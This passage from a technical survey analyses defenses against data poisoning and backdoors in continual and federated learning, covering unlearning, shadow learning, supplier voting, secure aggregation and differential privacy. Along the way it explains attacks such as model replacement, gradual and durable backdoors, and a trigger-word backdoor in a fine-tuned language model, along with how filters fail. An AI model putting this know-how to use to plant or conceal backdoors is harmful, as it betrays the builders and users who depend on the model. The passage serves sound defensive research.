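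SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019 for handling erasure requests, combines separate models with rollback. The builder splits the data into shards, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Within a shard, the builder adds the data in slices and saves the model before each one. To erase a record, the builder restores the copy saved before that record's slice and retrains only that model. This retraining needs the rest of the shard's data, so it is impossible if the builder has deleted that data. But if every supplier has its own shard, the builder can instead discard the whole model trained on a supplier's data.

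Voting also limits the damage before anyone notices the attack. A poisoned model can take one vote from the right answer and give it to the attacker's. If $n_a$ models would vote for the right class on a clean input and $n_b$ for the attacker's class, and the honest models ignore the trigger, the right answer still wins when

$$n_a - n_b > 2$$

With ten hospitals, a scan that seven models classify correctly is safe if one model's vote changes, because the correct class still wins by at least six votes to four. If only six models are correct, one changed vote could produce a tie. But each model learns from only one hospital's data, so it is likely to be less accurate. Voting also doesn't work if each supplier provides different classes, because a model trained only on cats can't recognize trucks.

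### Can the builder unlearn the poison?

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of certain data from an ordinary, undivided model. Retraining without that data does this exactly. Approximate methods try to save the effort. A simple one reverses training on the samples it wants the model to forget, $D_f$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f)$$

This step, of size $\eta$, moves the weights $\theta$ to increase the error, whereas ordinary training reduces it. Other methods fine-tune the model on the data it should remember, or combine this fine-tuning with the error-increasing step.

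The formula needs $D_f$, here the poisoned images, which the builder deleted with the rest of the delivery. Fine-tuning needs the other suppliers' data, which is also gone. Asking the suppliers for copies won't recover the poisoned images if the malicious supplier sends clean originals.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). Even with the poisoned samples and a generous computing budget, the methods didn't reliably remove the effects of the poison. The attacks included targeted poisoning, which makes a model misclassify particular inputs without a trigger, so the results for backdoors could differ. Still, methods that are unreliable with the poisoned samples are a weak basis for a builder who can't identify those samples.

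One form of unlearning needs no samples. Before deleting a delivery, the builder could save the weight change from training on it, $\Delta_t = \theta_t - \theta_{t-1}$, and subtract it later if the supplier turns out to be malicious. But every later update started from the changed weights, so the subtraction would leave a model that no training run produced, and its accuracy on the honest suppliers' classes could suffer. A strict contract might also count the saved difference as derived from the data.

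## Can suppliers run the checks without handing over their data?

Many suppliers, such as hospitals, keep their own records even when the builder isn't allowed to keep them. The builder can send the model to the suppliers, let them train or test it on their own computers, and collect only the results. But this gives a malicious supplier more power, because it controls part of the training as well as its data.

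### Training on data that stays with its owner

*Federated learning* trains one model on data held in many places. A typical round has three steps:

1. The builder sends the current model $G$ to $n$ suppliers.
2. Each supplier $i$ trains it on its own data, which gives a local model $L_i$, and returns the *update* $U_i = L_i - G$.
3. The builder averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

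$$G' = G + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i$$

Training can take thousands of rounds. If the suppliers' data brings new tasks over time, this becomes *federated continual learning*.

A malicious supplier can exploit the averaging by training a backdoored model $X$ and returning $n(X - G)$. Averaging cancels the factor of $n$, so if the honest updates are small, the new model is nearly identical to $X$. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) notes that this attack, called *model replacement*, can work with one malicious participant in a single round.

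### How small filtering errors add up

The builder can filter out suspicious updates, but a filter that works in one round may fail over thousands. In *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), Wang, Hayase and colleagues ran existing defenses for 12,000 rounds with 3% of participants malicious. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ASR eventually approached 100% for every defense. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it approached about 100%, 85% and 70% respectively.

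They call this *backdoor leakage*. Each round used 50 participants, of whom 1.5 on average were malicious. A filter that caught 95% of their updates would still let through about 900 poisoned ones in 12,000 rounds. Each has a small effect, but the honest data contains no triggered images to teach the model to ignore the trigger.

Leakage needs an attacker who takes part repeatedly, so a supplier that contributes to one short task has fewer chances. Wang and colleagues also distinguish their setting from continual learning, since they want a model that works on current data, whether or not it remembers earlier data.

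### Shadow learning

The defense, *shadow learning*, trains two models at once. The *backbone* trains on unfiltered data from every supplier. It picks up the backdoor, but it stays accurate because it also trains on all the honest data. The *shadow model* starts from random weights and trains only on data from suppliers that pass a filter, and the builder stops training it early.

In use, every input goes to the backbone first. The builder accepts the backbone's prediction unless it is the attacker's target class, in which case the builder uses the shadow model's prediction instead. For example, if the target class is "cat" and the backbone labels a truck with a trigger as "cat", the builder uses the label from the shadow model, which was trained on little poisoned data.

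The filter is a version of SPECTRE. Each supplier uses the backbone to calculate feature vectors for its samples of the target class and sends the builder their average, $h_i$. The builder reduces these averages to a few dimensions, then estimates their center $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a method that a minority of outliers can't distort much. It rescales each average:

$$\tilde{h}_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(h_i - \hat\mu)$$

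The averages from honest suppliers now vary about equally in every direction, so the poisoned ones stand out. The builder takes the largest number of suppliers it thinks could be malicious and excludes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest-scoring.

Early stopping works because the model may learn its real task before it learns the backdoor. With 3% malicious participants, the EMNIST model reached 99% accuracy while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With 25%, it learned the backdoor first. Early stopping alone therefore fails when a large share of participants are malicious, so the filter is used to reduce that share enough for early stopping to work.

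Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the filter can reduce a malicious share $\alpha$ to the order of $\alpha^3$, which would turn 15% into about 0.3%. But the proof requires at least on the order of $d^2/\alpha^3$ participants, where $d$ is the number of features. For 32 features and a 15% malicious share, that is about 300,000 participants, ignoring constant factors, so the proof gives no guarantee to a builder with ten suppliers.

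The experiments used 50 participants per round. The attacker put a black square in the corner of some images and changed their labels. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent after long training, next to the best result from any competing defense.

| Dataset | Best other defense, 15% malicious | Shadow learning, 15% malicious | Best other defense, 45% malicious | Shadow learning, 45% malicious |
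|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 98.73 | 0.67 | 98.84 | 5.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.75 | 1.40 | 88.91 | 18.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.78 | 7.65 | 82.51 | 22.47 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 55.19 | 7.20 | 62.79 | 15.19 |

Accuracy on EMNIST stayed above 99.5%. Splitting predictions between the models matters most when the data changes. In one test, four of the ten digits became rare partway through training. Shadow learning kept an accuracy of 99.72% and an attack success rate of 1.03%. Using the shadow model for every prediction was clearly worse because it had been trained on too few examples of the rare digits.

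The builder doesn't need to know the target class. It can train one shadow model per candidate class for 50 rounds and keep the models whose filters find the clearest outliers. On EMNIST, this found the target every time if the builder could rule out at least one of the ten classes, and was slightly less reliable otherwise. But for a model with 200 classes, the builder would have to start 200 shadow models.

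#### What if only the attacker has the target class?

The filter compares suppliers with each other, so it works best when their data is similar. Wang and colleagues also tested it on EMNIST divided by the people who wrote the digits, which makes participants differ as they would in practice. With 15% malicious participants, the ASR was lower when participants revealed more. It was 1.07% if they sent separate feature vectors for their target-class samples and 3.07% if they sent one average for that class. The filter hardly worked in the most private version, where participants sent only an average over all their samples and the ASR was 57.19%.

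A shortage of honest examples is a greater problem for continual learning. In another test, honest participants had fewer and fewer images of the target class while the attackers kept theirs. When poisoned samples made up 26% of that class, the attack success rate was 14.71%, and at 64% it was 74.58%. Stopping the shadow model earlier reduced these rates to 4.18% and 33.78%, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

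In class-incremental learning, a malicious supplier may be the only source of cat data. The filter then has no other supplier's average to compare with the attacker's, and the shadow model can learn about cats only from the attacker. The three hospitals in the X-ray example all supply normal scans, so their averages can be compared, but three averages are far too few to estimate a covariance. Shadow learning is more promising for a builder with hundreds of suppliers that all provide the same classes.

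### Letting suppliers vote

Andreina and colleagues have suppliers test each new model on their own data. After every round, the builder sends the proposed model and the last few accepted ones to a group of validating suppliers. For every class, each supplier measures the change in the share of that class's images that the model gets wrong, and in the share of other images that it wrongly puts in that class. A supplier votes to reject the update if these changes are unusual compared with those from recent rounds. If the votes to reject reach a quorum $q$, the builder discards the update and returns to the previous model.

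In the experiments, a single attacker attempted model replacement against ten validators, with a quorum of five and a history of 20 rounds. The suppliers detected every poisoned update on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean updates on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the builder ran the same test alone on its own small dataset, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean updates on CIFAR-10. Each experiment had only a few poisoned updates, so the true detection rate could be below 100%.

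Sending the history requires about 200 megabytes of data transfer per validator per round, or perhaps 20 with compression. That is manageable for ten companies but could be a problem for phones.

#### Ten suppliers, one or four of them malicious

Suppose all ten suppliers vote, and two thirds of the honest ones recognise a poisoned update. For simplicity, honest suppliers never reject a clean update. Malicious suppliers vote to accept poisoned updates and reject clean ones.

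| Malicious suppliers | Quorum | Votes against a poisoned update | Result | Votes against a clean update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | Rejected | 1 | Accepted |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | Accepted | 4 | Accepted |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Rejected | 4 | Rejected |

The vote works with one malicious supplier, and the builder would accept a clean update even if three honest suppliers mistakenly voted to reject it. With four malicious suppliers, no quorum works. If rejecting an update takes five votes, the backdoor gets in, and if it takes four, the attackers can block every update despite being a minority. For four attackers to fail, at least five of the six honest suppliers would have to recognise the backdoor.

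Let $a$ be the share of honest suppliers that recognise a poisoned update and $m$ the number of malicious suppliers. The honest votes must outnumber the malicious ones:

$$a(n - m) > m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m < \frac{a\,n}{1 + a}$$

Andreina and colleagues estimate that a group of ten suppliers checking updates can tolerate up to three malicious members, whether 50% or 60% of the honest suppliers judge correctly. This estimate ignores honest suppliers that mistakenly reject clean updates. A stricter condition elsewhere in their paper counts those mistakes. Under that condition, the group can tolerate only one malicious member if 60% of the honest suppliers judge correctly, whether the update is clean or backdoored.

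### A backdoor that leaves the scores unchanged

Honest suppliers have no images with the trigger, so they can't measure the backdoor itself. They can only notice side effects on ordinary images, and a careful attacker tries not to cause any.

The tests by Andreina and colleagues made detection easier in two ways. First, the attack used model replacement, which changes the model a lot at once. Second, the CIFAR-10 backdoor made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. Because striped backgrounds occur naturally, training this rule may also affect how the model classifies other images. Andreina and colleagues designed their check for such *semantic* backdoors and suggest that other types may need other checks.

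They also tested an attacker who adjusted the poisoned update until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. The suppliers and the builder, voting together, still caught every attempt, because the attacker couldn't predict the model's errors on other people's images. But a backdoor that responds only to an artificial pattern needn't cause such errors. The backdoor of Nguyen and colleagues lowered overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 100 suppliers gives each about 50 images per class, so one additional mistake changes a class's error rate by two points, and a supplier could easily miss a backdoor that lowered accuracy by one point.

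An attacker can also add a backdoor gradually, as *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) describes. The attack consistently worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs and could succeed with only 0.1% of participants, given enough rounds. Comparing each model with its recent predecessors is a poor way to find such an attack, because the predecessors already contain part of the backdoor.

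New tasks could set off false alarms. Andreina and colleagues found that honest updates change the error rates a lot while the model is immature, so they turned on the check only after about 500 rounds. A delivery of 20 new classes could cause similar changes.

Suppliers could test for backdoors more directly than by comparing error rates. For example, each could use Neural Cleanse to search for triggers on its own images. They could also carry out feature shift tuning as federated training, which would train the new classifier on all the surviving images of each class instead of six. But the malicious supplier would also take part, and could plant its backdoor again during the repair. No one seems to have tested feature shift tuning combined with federated training.

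### Secure aggregation hides the attacker too

Keeping records at the supplier doesn't make federated learning private, because an update can reveal information about the data behind it. *Secure aggregation* lets the builder learn the sum of all updates without seeing any single one. In a common version, each pair of suppliers $i < j$ agrees on a random mask $r_{ij}$. One adds it and the other subtracts it, so supplier $i$ sends

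$$\tilde{U}_i = U_i + \sum_{j > i} r_{ij} - \sum_{j < i} r_{ji}$$

Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum.

Filters can't work on masked updates. Suppose nine updates have a value of 0 in some direction and a malicious one has a value of 1. The average is 0.1, the same as if all ten suppliers had sent 0.1. Wang and colleagues concede that shadow learning doesn't currently allow secure aggregation, though they think a more complex protocol could make it possible. Newer defenses have the same problem if they need to examine each participant's contribution. *FilterFL* (2025) uses generators to extract what each uploaded model has learned and keeps backdoored models out of the average. *FedSurrogate* (2026) tries to identify malicious participants and assumes they are a minority.

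Suppliers can still vote because they test only the combined model. But if they vote against it, the builder must reject the whole round, including the honest updates, and doesn't learn who caused the problem. If all ten suppliers take part in every round, one attacker can stop training by sending a detectable backdoor each time. The builder could repeat the round without one supplier to see whether the model then passes, but subtracting the new sum from the old one would reveal roughly what that supplier had sent, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

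Secure aggregation also hides nothing if only one supplier trains at a time, because the sum is then just that supplier's update. This would happen if hospitals A, B and C delivered in different years.

### Checking updates without seeing them

Cryptography makes it possible to check an update without reading it. With *secret sharing*, a supplier splits its update $U$ into a random vector $s$ and the remainder $U - s$, and sends one to each of two servers. Neither part alone reveals anything about the update. The servers can jointly calculate whether the update is too large or too far from the others and disclose only the result. They can add without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply or compare, so a complex filter is slow. The builder also needs an independent organisation to run the second server, because two servers that combine their parts can reconstruct every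 update.

*Homomorphic encryption* allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so one server can be enough. It takes much more computing than calculating on unencrypted numbers, and someone other than the builder must control the decryption key. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) reports a defense that detected 100% of poisoned images even when the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The paper is a preprint, so the result needs independent confirmation.

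*Trusted hardware* runs a program in a protected part of a processor and issues a signed statement of which program ran. On the builder's side, it could decrypt the updates, filter them and release only the sum. On a supplier's side, it could show that the supplier used the agreed training program, which would rule out model replacement. Wang and colleagues suggest it for this purpose because they assume that even malicious participants calculate their updates correctly. Trusted hardware takes less computing than encryption, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors.

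A *cryptographic commitment* binds a supplier to its data without revealing it. The supplier combines each file with a random number and calculates a hash, then hashes the results in pairs until one short code remains. It gives this code to the builder before training. If hospital A commits to 5,000 scans, it can later prove that a given scan was among them by showing the scan, its random number and about 13 other hashes. It can't swap the scan for a clean version without changing the code. A *zero-knowledge proof* could also show that an update came from training on exactly those scans, without revealing them. Such a proof has to cover every step of the training, so for a large model it would take far more computation than the training.

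None of these methods can prove that nobody tampered with the data before it was committed. If an employee at hospital A adds the pattern before the hospital commits to its scans, the commitment is still valid, the hardware runs the right program and the proof is correct. Scanners that sign each image when they take it could help, as long as the employee can't use the scanner's signing key.

Encrypting the comparison between updates also doesn't help a filter detect a malicious update that resembles honest ones. *ShadowFPT* (2026) presents an attack on federated learners that train prompts for a shared frozen network, much like the learners that Nguyen and colleagues attacked. Honest prompt updates can differ widely between participants. The attack uses the way the frozen network represents the trigger, so the malicious prompt update needn't look unusual.

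### Defenses for federated continual learning

Most recent studies deal with either federated backdoors or forgetting, but a few, such as *SacFL* (Zhong, Bao and colleagues, 2025), deal with both. *SacFL* splits the model into an *encoder*, which changes little between tasks, and a small *decoder*, which changes a lot. Each participant keeps a decoder for every old task and detects a new task from a shift in the encoder's output. The server uses the old decoders and public data resembling the old tasks to judge whether the new task is an attack. If so, it doesn't store the new decoder, and it switches to Krum, a method that favors updates close to the others.

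This needs no stored records from the suppliers, so a builder could use it under fairly strict contracts. But a backdoor that leaves old tasks intact may look like a harmless new task. Krum also may not protect well over a long period. In Wang and colleagues' tests on EMNIST, the attack success rate against a variant called Multi-Krum ended at 100%.

*FedRNC* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects wrong labels in federated class-incremental learning by comparing stored samples with clean class prototypes. It addresses accidental errors, but the same comparison might catch a label-flip attack. It would not catch a clean-label attack, and the builder would need prototypes it knows are clean.

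Separating the suppliers may work better than filtering them. *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps each participant's local model out of the average and trains it only on that participant's data, while the participants still share some knowledge. The attack success rate stayed below 2.5% on five datasets from differing sources, such as photographs and drawings. This method resembles giving each supplier its own expert and suits hospitals with different scanners, but the experiments didn't involve a sequence of tasks.

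Attacks on prompt-based learners are also more advanced than the defenses here. In *BadPromptFL* (2025), malicious participants optimize a trigger and a prompt together, and averaging then spreads the poisoned prompt to everyone. The attack success rate exceeded 90% with only a few malicious participants. *SABRE-FL* (2025) describes a similar attack with a trigger too faint to see. Both attacks can work without altering the underlying network.

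### When a supplier leaves or deletes its records

A malicious supplier's backdoor can remain in the model after the supplier leaves. Honest updates dilute a simple backdoor, but attackers can prepare for this. Neves found that the gradual backdoor often lasted long after the attack had ended. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes another attack, Chameleon, that also remains effective after the attackers stop participating. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) makes a backdoor last by choosing a trigger as unrelated as possible to the model's ordinary task, so that honest training hardly affects the backdoor.

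Shadow learning offers some protection, because the builder periodically trains a new shadow model on data from the remaining suppliers. The backbone keeps the backdoor, but the new shadow model no longer learns from the attacker's data. This works only if other suppliers have examples of the target class. If the departed supplier was the only source of cat data, nobody can train a new shadow model to recognise cats.

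Losing an honest supplier weakens the checks. Suppose three of ten suppliers are malicious and two thirds of the honest ones recognise a poisoned update. The seven honest suppliers cast at least four votes against it, so a quorum of four works. If two honest suppliers leave, the remaining five cast only three votes against it, which the three attackers can match. In class-incremental learning, the tests also lose the departed suppliers' classes, so later damage to those classes goes unnoticed.

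If a supplier deletes its data but continues to take part, the effect is much the same as if it had left. The commitments survive, but they can only confirm that a file someone produces is the original. They can't recover a deleted file or show whether it contained a trigger. The contract should require suppliers to keep their deliveries until the builder's checks are complete. If a patient asks for erasure, the hospital should delete the random number along with the scan, so that nobody can use the remaining hash to test whether a particular scan was in the delivery.

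Secure aggregation makes a supplier's departure harder to deal with. A builder that received each update separately could try to subtract the departed supplier's updates, or retrain from an earlier model using the other suppliers' saved updates. If it saw only sums, it wouldn't know what to subtract, so it would have to return to a copy of the model from before that supplier joined and ask the others to train again, which they can do only with the records they still have.

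## Does differential privacy protect against both leaks and backdoors?

Federated learning keeps records with the suppliers, but the finished model can still reveal facts about individual patients. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by limiting how much any one record can change the model. The same limit applies to a poisoned record, so a builder might hope to prevent both leaks and backdoors with one method.

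### The guarantee for one record

Training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models. A training method $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two *neighbouring* datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\epsilon$ means strong privacy. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often $10^{-5}$.

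Suppose an attacker must guess whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data, and both answers are equally likely. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses a formula for such tests that, ignoring $\delta$, gives a maximum accuracy of $e^{\epsilon}/(1 + e^{\epsilon})$. That is 52% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, 73% at $\epsilon = 1$ and 95% at $\epsilon = 3$. At $\epsilon = 3$, a builder would therefore need more than the formal guarantee to persuade a regulator that its model is anonymous.

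Papers define neighbouring datasets differently. Jagielski and colleagues replace one record in $D$ with another to get $D'$, while Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA*, add or remove a record. An attacker who alters an image makes one change under the first definition but two under the second (a removal and an addition). The same $\epsilon$ can therefore give different protection against poisoning.

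### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) made practical for neural networks. Each training step works as follows:

1. The builder draws a random batch $B$ and calculates the gradient $g_i$ of every sample separately.
2. It *clips* the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a limit $C$ to exactly that length.
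3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the weights with the result.

The gradient for the update is

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{|B|} \left( \sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I) \right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one sample changes the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. A procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy cost of all the steps to obtain the total $\epsilon$.

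Calculating each sample's gradient separately is the slowest part of DP-SGD, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023). Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, so it skips this step.

### From one record to 25

An attacker can alter more than one record. Let $D_0$ be the clean dataset and $D_k$ the same dataset with $k$ records changed. The attacker could get from one to the other by changing a single record at a time, so the guarantee applies at every step. With $\delta = 0$,

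$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D_{k-1}) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\epsilon} \Pr[M(D_0) \in S]$$

If $\delta$ is not zero, the right-hand side grows by $\delta\,(e^{k\epsilon} - 1)/(e^{\epsilon} - 1)$. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used this argument in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* to propose differential privacy as a defense against poisoning.

To apply it to the 25-image attack, let $S$ be the set of models that assign most triggered images to the attacker's class. Suppose that clean training would produce such a model with a probability of 0.001. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the probability after poisoning is at most

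$$0.001 \times e^{25 \times 0.1} \approx 0.012$$

At $\epsilon = 1$, the same calculation gives a bound of about 72 million, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The table shows how quickly the bound passes 1 under each definition of neighbours.

| $\epsilon$ | Bound if a replacement is one change | Bound if a replacement is two changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
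| 0.2 | 0.15 | None |
| 1 | None | None |

A $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ would add only about 0.001 to the value of 0.012. The starting probability of 0.001 is an assumption, because Nguyen and colleagues' four tests on clean learners are far too few to establish a probability that low.

### Why not protect against a whole supplier?

A malicious supplier can alter everything it delivers. An average ImageNet-R class has 120 images, so keeping the bound at 0.012 would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.02. For a hospital with 5,000 normal scans, $\epsilon$ would have to be 0.0005.

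The builder could instead define neighbouring datasets as those that differ by one supplier's whole delivery, and clip each supplier's total contribution. But if only one supplier provides examples of cats, the guarantee prevents the model from learning about cats. Without that supplier's data, the model has practically no chance of recognising them, and the guarantee allows only a slightly higher chance with the data.

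Learning is at least possible with three hospitals that all provide the same two classes, but the noise would have to hide the effect of any one hospital's data, about a third of the total. Supplier-level privacy makes more sense with hundreds of suppliers, because each contributes little of the data.

### Experiments often go better than the theory

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report the most useful test for builders of language models. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training texts and gave those texts the target label. All figures in the table except the record counts are percentages, averaged over five runs.

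| Poisoned records | ASR, no defense | ASR, $\epsilon = 8$ | ASR, $\epsilon = 1$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 8$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.43 | 2.43 | 1.26 | 94.38 | 90.34 |
| 67 | 98.93 | 3.60 | 1.96 | 94.22 | 90.09 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.67 | 50.19 | 94.08 | 89.54 |
| 3,367 | 100.00 | 97.29 | 98.55 | 93.81 | 88.12 |

A model trained normally on clean data was 95.76% accurate, so DP-SGD lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at $\epsilon = 8$ and up to 7.6 at $\epsilon = 1$.

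DP-SGD stopped the attack with 67 poisoned records, even though the group bound gives no useful guarantee for that many at either value of $\epsilon$. With 3,367 poisoned records, DP-SGD failed completely. The 25 poisoned images used by Nguyen and colleagues are 0.1% of ImageNet-R, the same share as the 67 records here. But in continual learning with ten tasks, the builder trains on about 2,400 images at a time, so 25 images are about 1% of the data for one task. At that share, the attack on the language model still worked about half the time. This comparison is rough because the models and attacks are very different.

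Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found similarly strong protection for images. They used CIFAR-10 and a label-flip attack with a small patch as the trigger. When they poisoned 10% of one class (about 500 images), DP-SGD at $\epsilon = 2$ kept the ASR at 1% or less. Accuracy was 88.67%, compared with 91.24% without a defense. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 1, the ASR rose as they poisoned more of the class.

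Their best defense was not private. It was a version of PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their noisy votes to provide the labels for a final model. PATE resisted backdoors best with the noise switched off, as long as a label needed a large majority of the votes. This supports letting separately trained models vote, but not the idea that privacy itself stops the backdoor.

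Razmi and colleagues also tested ALIBI, which protects only the labels, by adding noise to them. Its accuracy was 89.53%, slightly higher than DP-SGD's, with the same low ASR. There is little reason to expect ALIBI to stop a clean-label attack.

#### Clipping does much of the work

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that poisoned samples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones. Clipping removes this size advantage even without added noise, but without noise there is no privacy guarantee.

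They tested clipping against a clean-label attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen input without a trigger. With a single poisoned sample, clipping cut the attacker's success rate from 46.58% to 9.33% on a set of shopping records. With several poisoned samples, the attacker succeeded at least 94.67% of the time at every clipping limit, but needed about five samples on average where one had been enough without clipping. Adding enough noise to cut the success rate to 7.14% reduced the model's accuracy by about three quarters.

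Clipping limits each sample's effect on the weights, but the effects of several poisoned samples still add up when they all push the weights in the same direction. This is why DP-SGD works against small numbers of poisoned samples and fails against large ones.

An attacker can also design poison for a learner that clips gradients. Jagielski and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors barely affected their clipped models. They then looked for the direction in which the weights vary least from one training run to the next. Even a small push in that direction stands out, so the poisoned samples don't need large gradients. This attack showed that the true $\epsilon$ of DP-SGD was at least about a tenth of the calculated value. A builder who trains at a calculated $\epsilon$ of 1 therefore can't count on much better protection than $\epsilon = 0.1$ would give. For 25 images, that is the bound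 of 0.012 at best.

Nobody seems to have tested DP-SGD against the attack by Nguyen and colleagues. The attack changes images so faintly that their gradients may not be unusually large, in which case clipping might do little. A trigger designed to survive later training could also be less sensitive to noise.

#### The builder has to add the noise

In federated learning, each supplier may clip and add noise on its own computers, but a malicious supplier can skip this. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tested such an attacker at $\epsilon = 1$ and found an ASR of nearly 100% when the builder had no other defense. An attacker who followed the rules had a much lower ASR. The builder should therefore clip and add noise itself, or require proof that the supplier ran the agreed program.

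### What happens to the privacy cost over many tasks?

Continual learning has an advantage here if every record belongs to only one task. Liu and colleagues prove that a sequence of private tasks then has the $\epsilon$ of its least private task, so ten tasks at $\epsilon = 1$ give a total of 1, not 10. Each record directly affects only one round of training, and it affects later rounds only through that round's private result. Further processing of a private result doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original records again.

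The guarantee covers individual records rather than people. If a patient has scans from hospital A in 2027 and hospital B in 2028, their records appear in two tasks, and the privacy losses add up. The influence of a malicious supplier that delivers poisoned data several times also adds up.

Replay loses the advantage because it reuses old records. Suppose the builder trains ten tasks at $\epsilon = 0.1$ each and replays a record from the first task in all the others. By simple addition, that record's total is $\epsilon = 1$. If the buffer contains all 25 poisoned images, the bound on the backdoor rises from 0.012 to a value too large to be useful. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but each replay still adds to it. The builder could keep the total at 0.1 by training each task at 0.01, but that would take far more noise.

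The buffer also contains unprotected records. Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, list three earlier private learners that keep such a buffer. They point out that the buffer could leak, or violate the GDPR's rules on data minimisation and storage limitation, even if the model's weights are private.

Their own methods need no buffer. One trains a separate small module for each task with DP-SGD. The other keeps only a noisy sum of feature vectors for each class, which serves as a private class prototype. The network that calculates the features stays frozen, so training can't amplify a faint trigger as it does when the weights change. That might make the second method harder to backdoor, but this is untested.

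Tobaben and colleagues also describe a leak that noise in the weights doesn't prevent. If a delivery contains one patient with a rare diagnosis and the model gains a class for it, the new class reveals that the patient was in the data. The builder can use part of the privacy budget to choose which classes to add, or start with a long public list of diagnoses.

### Privacy makes forgetting worse

Liu and colleagues compared private and ordinary training on 20 tasks from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. At $\epsilon = 3$, the private model learned new tasks about as well as the ordinary one. But after 15 more tasks, its accuracy on the early ones was 44.20%, compared with 51.17% for the ordinary model.

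They used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights alone and adds the product $BA$ of two small matrices. If the builder trains both privately, the noise terms $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ also multiply:

$$(B + \xi_B)(A + \xi_A) - BA = B\xi_A + \xi_B A + \xi_B \xi_A$$

Fixing $A$ leaves only the term $\xi_B A$. Their method, DP-SPA, fixes $A$ for each task, taking half of its directions from earlier private updates and half from the public pretrained weights. Neither source adds any privacy loss. The table gives the final accuracy on ImageNet-R after 20 tasks, in percent.

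| Method | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, both matrices trained | 3.26 | 45.83 |
| LoRA, $A$ fixed | 34.45 | 64.54 |
| DP-SPA | 48.69 | 68.14 |

DP-SPA's accuracy is respectable at $\epsilon = 3$. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues measured 60.51% for L2P without privacy, though in a different setup. But the group bound for 25 images is useless even at $\epsilon = 1$, where DP-SPA has already lost almost 20 points of accuracy. The $\epsilon$ of 0.1 from the worked example would require much more noise.

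DP-SPA could even help a backdoor persist. To protect old skills, it shrinks new changes in the directions that earlier tasks used most. If an early delivery was poisoned, those directions may include the backdoor, and DP-SPA would then protect it just as a weight penalty such as EWC does. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Synthetic data from private generators

A builder can avoid the privacy loss from replaying real records by training a generator with differential privacy and replaying its images instead. The builder uses the real records only once, to train the generator. Producing and replaying more images causes no further privacy loss, because these steps use only the trained generator, which is already differentially private. Ordinary generative replay lacks this guarantee because its generator is trained without differential privacy.

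There is little evidence on how well private synthetic data works in continual learning. Tobaben and colleagues describe two earlier methods, one that trains a generator privately and one that privately learns a small set of artificial samples for the task. Both had results only on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Tobaben and colleagues didn't use synthetic data but consider it promising because private generation methods have become much more powerful.

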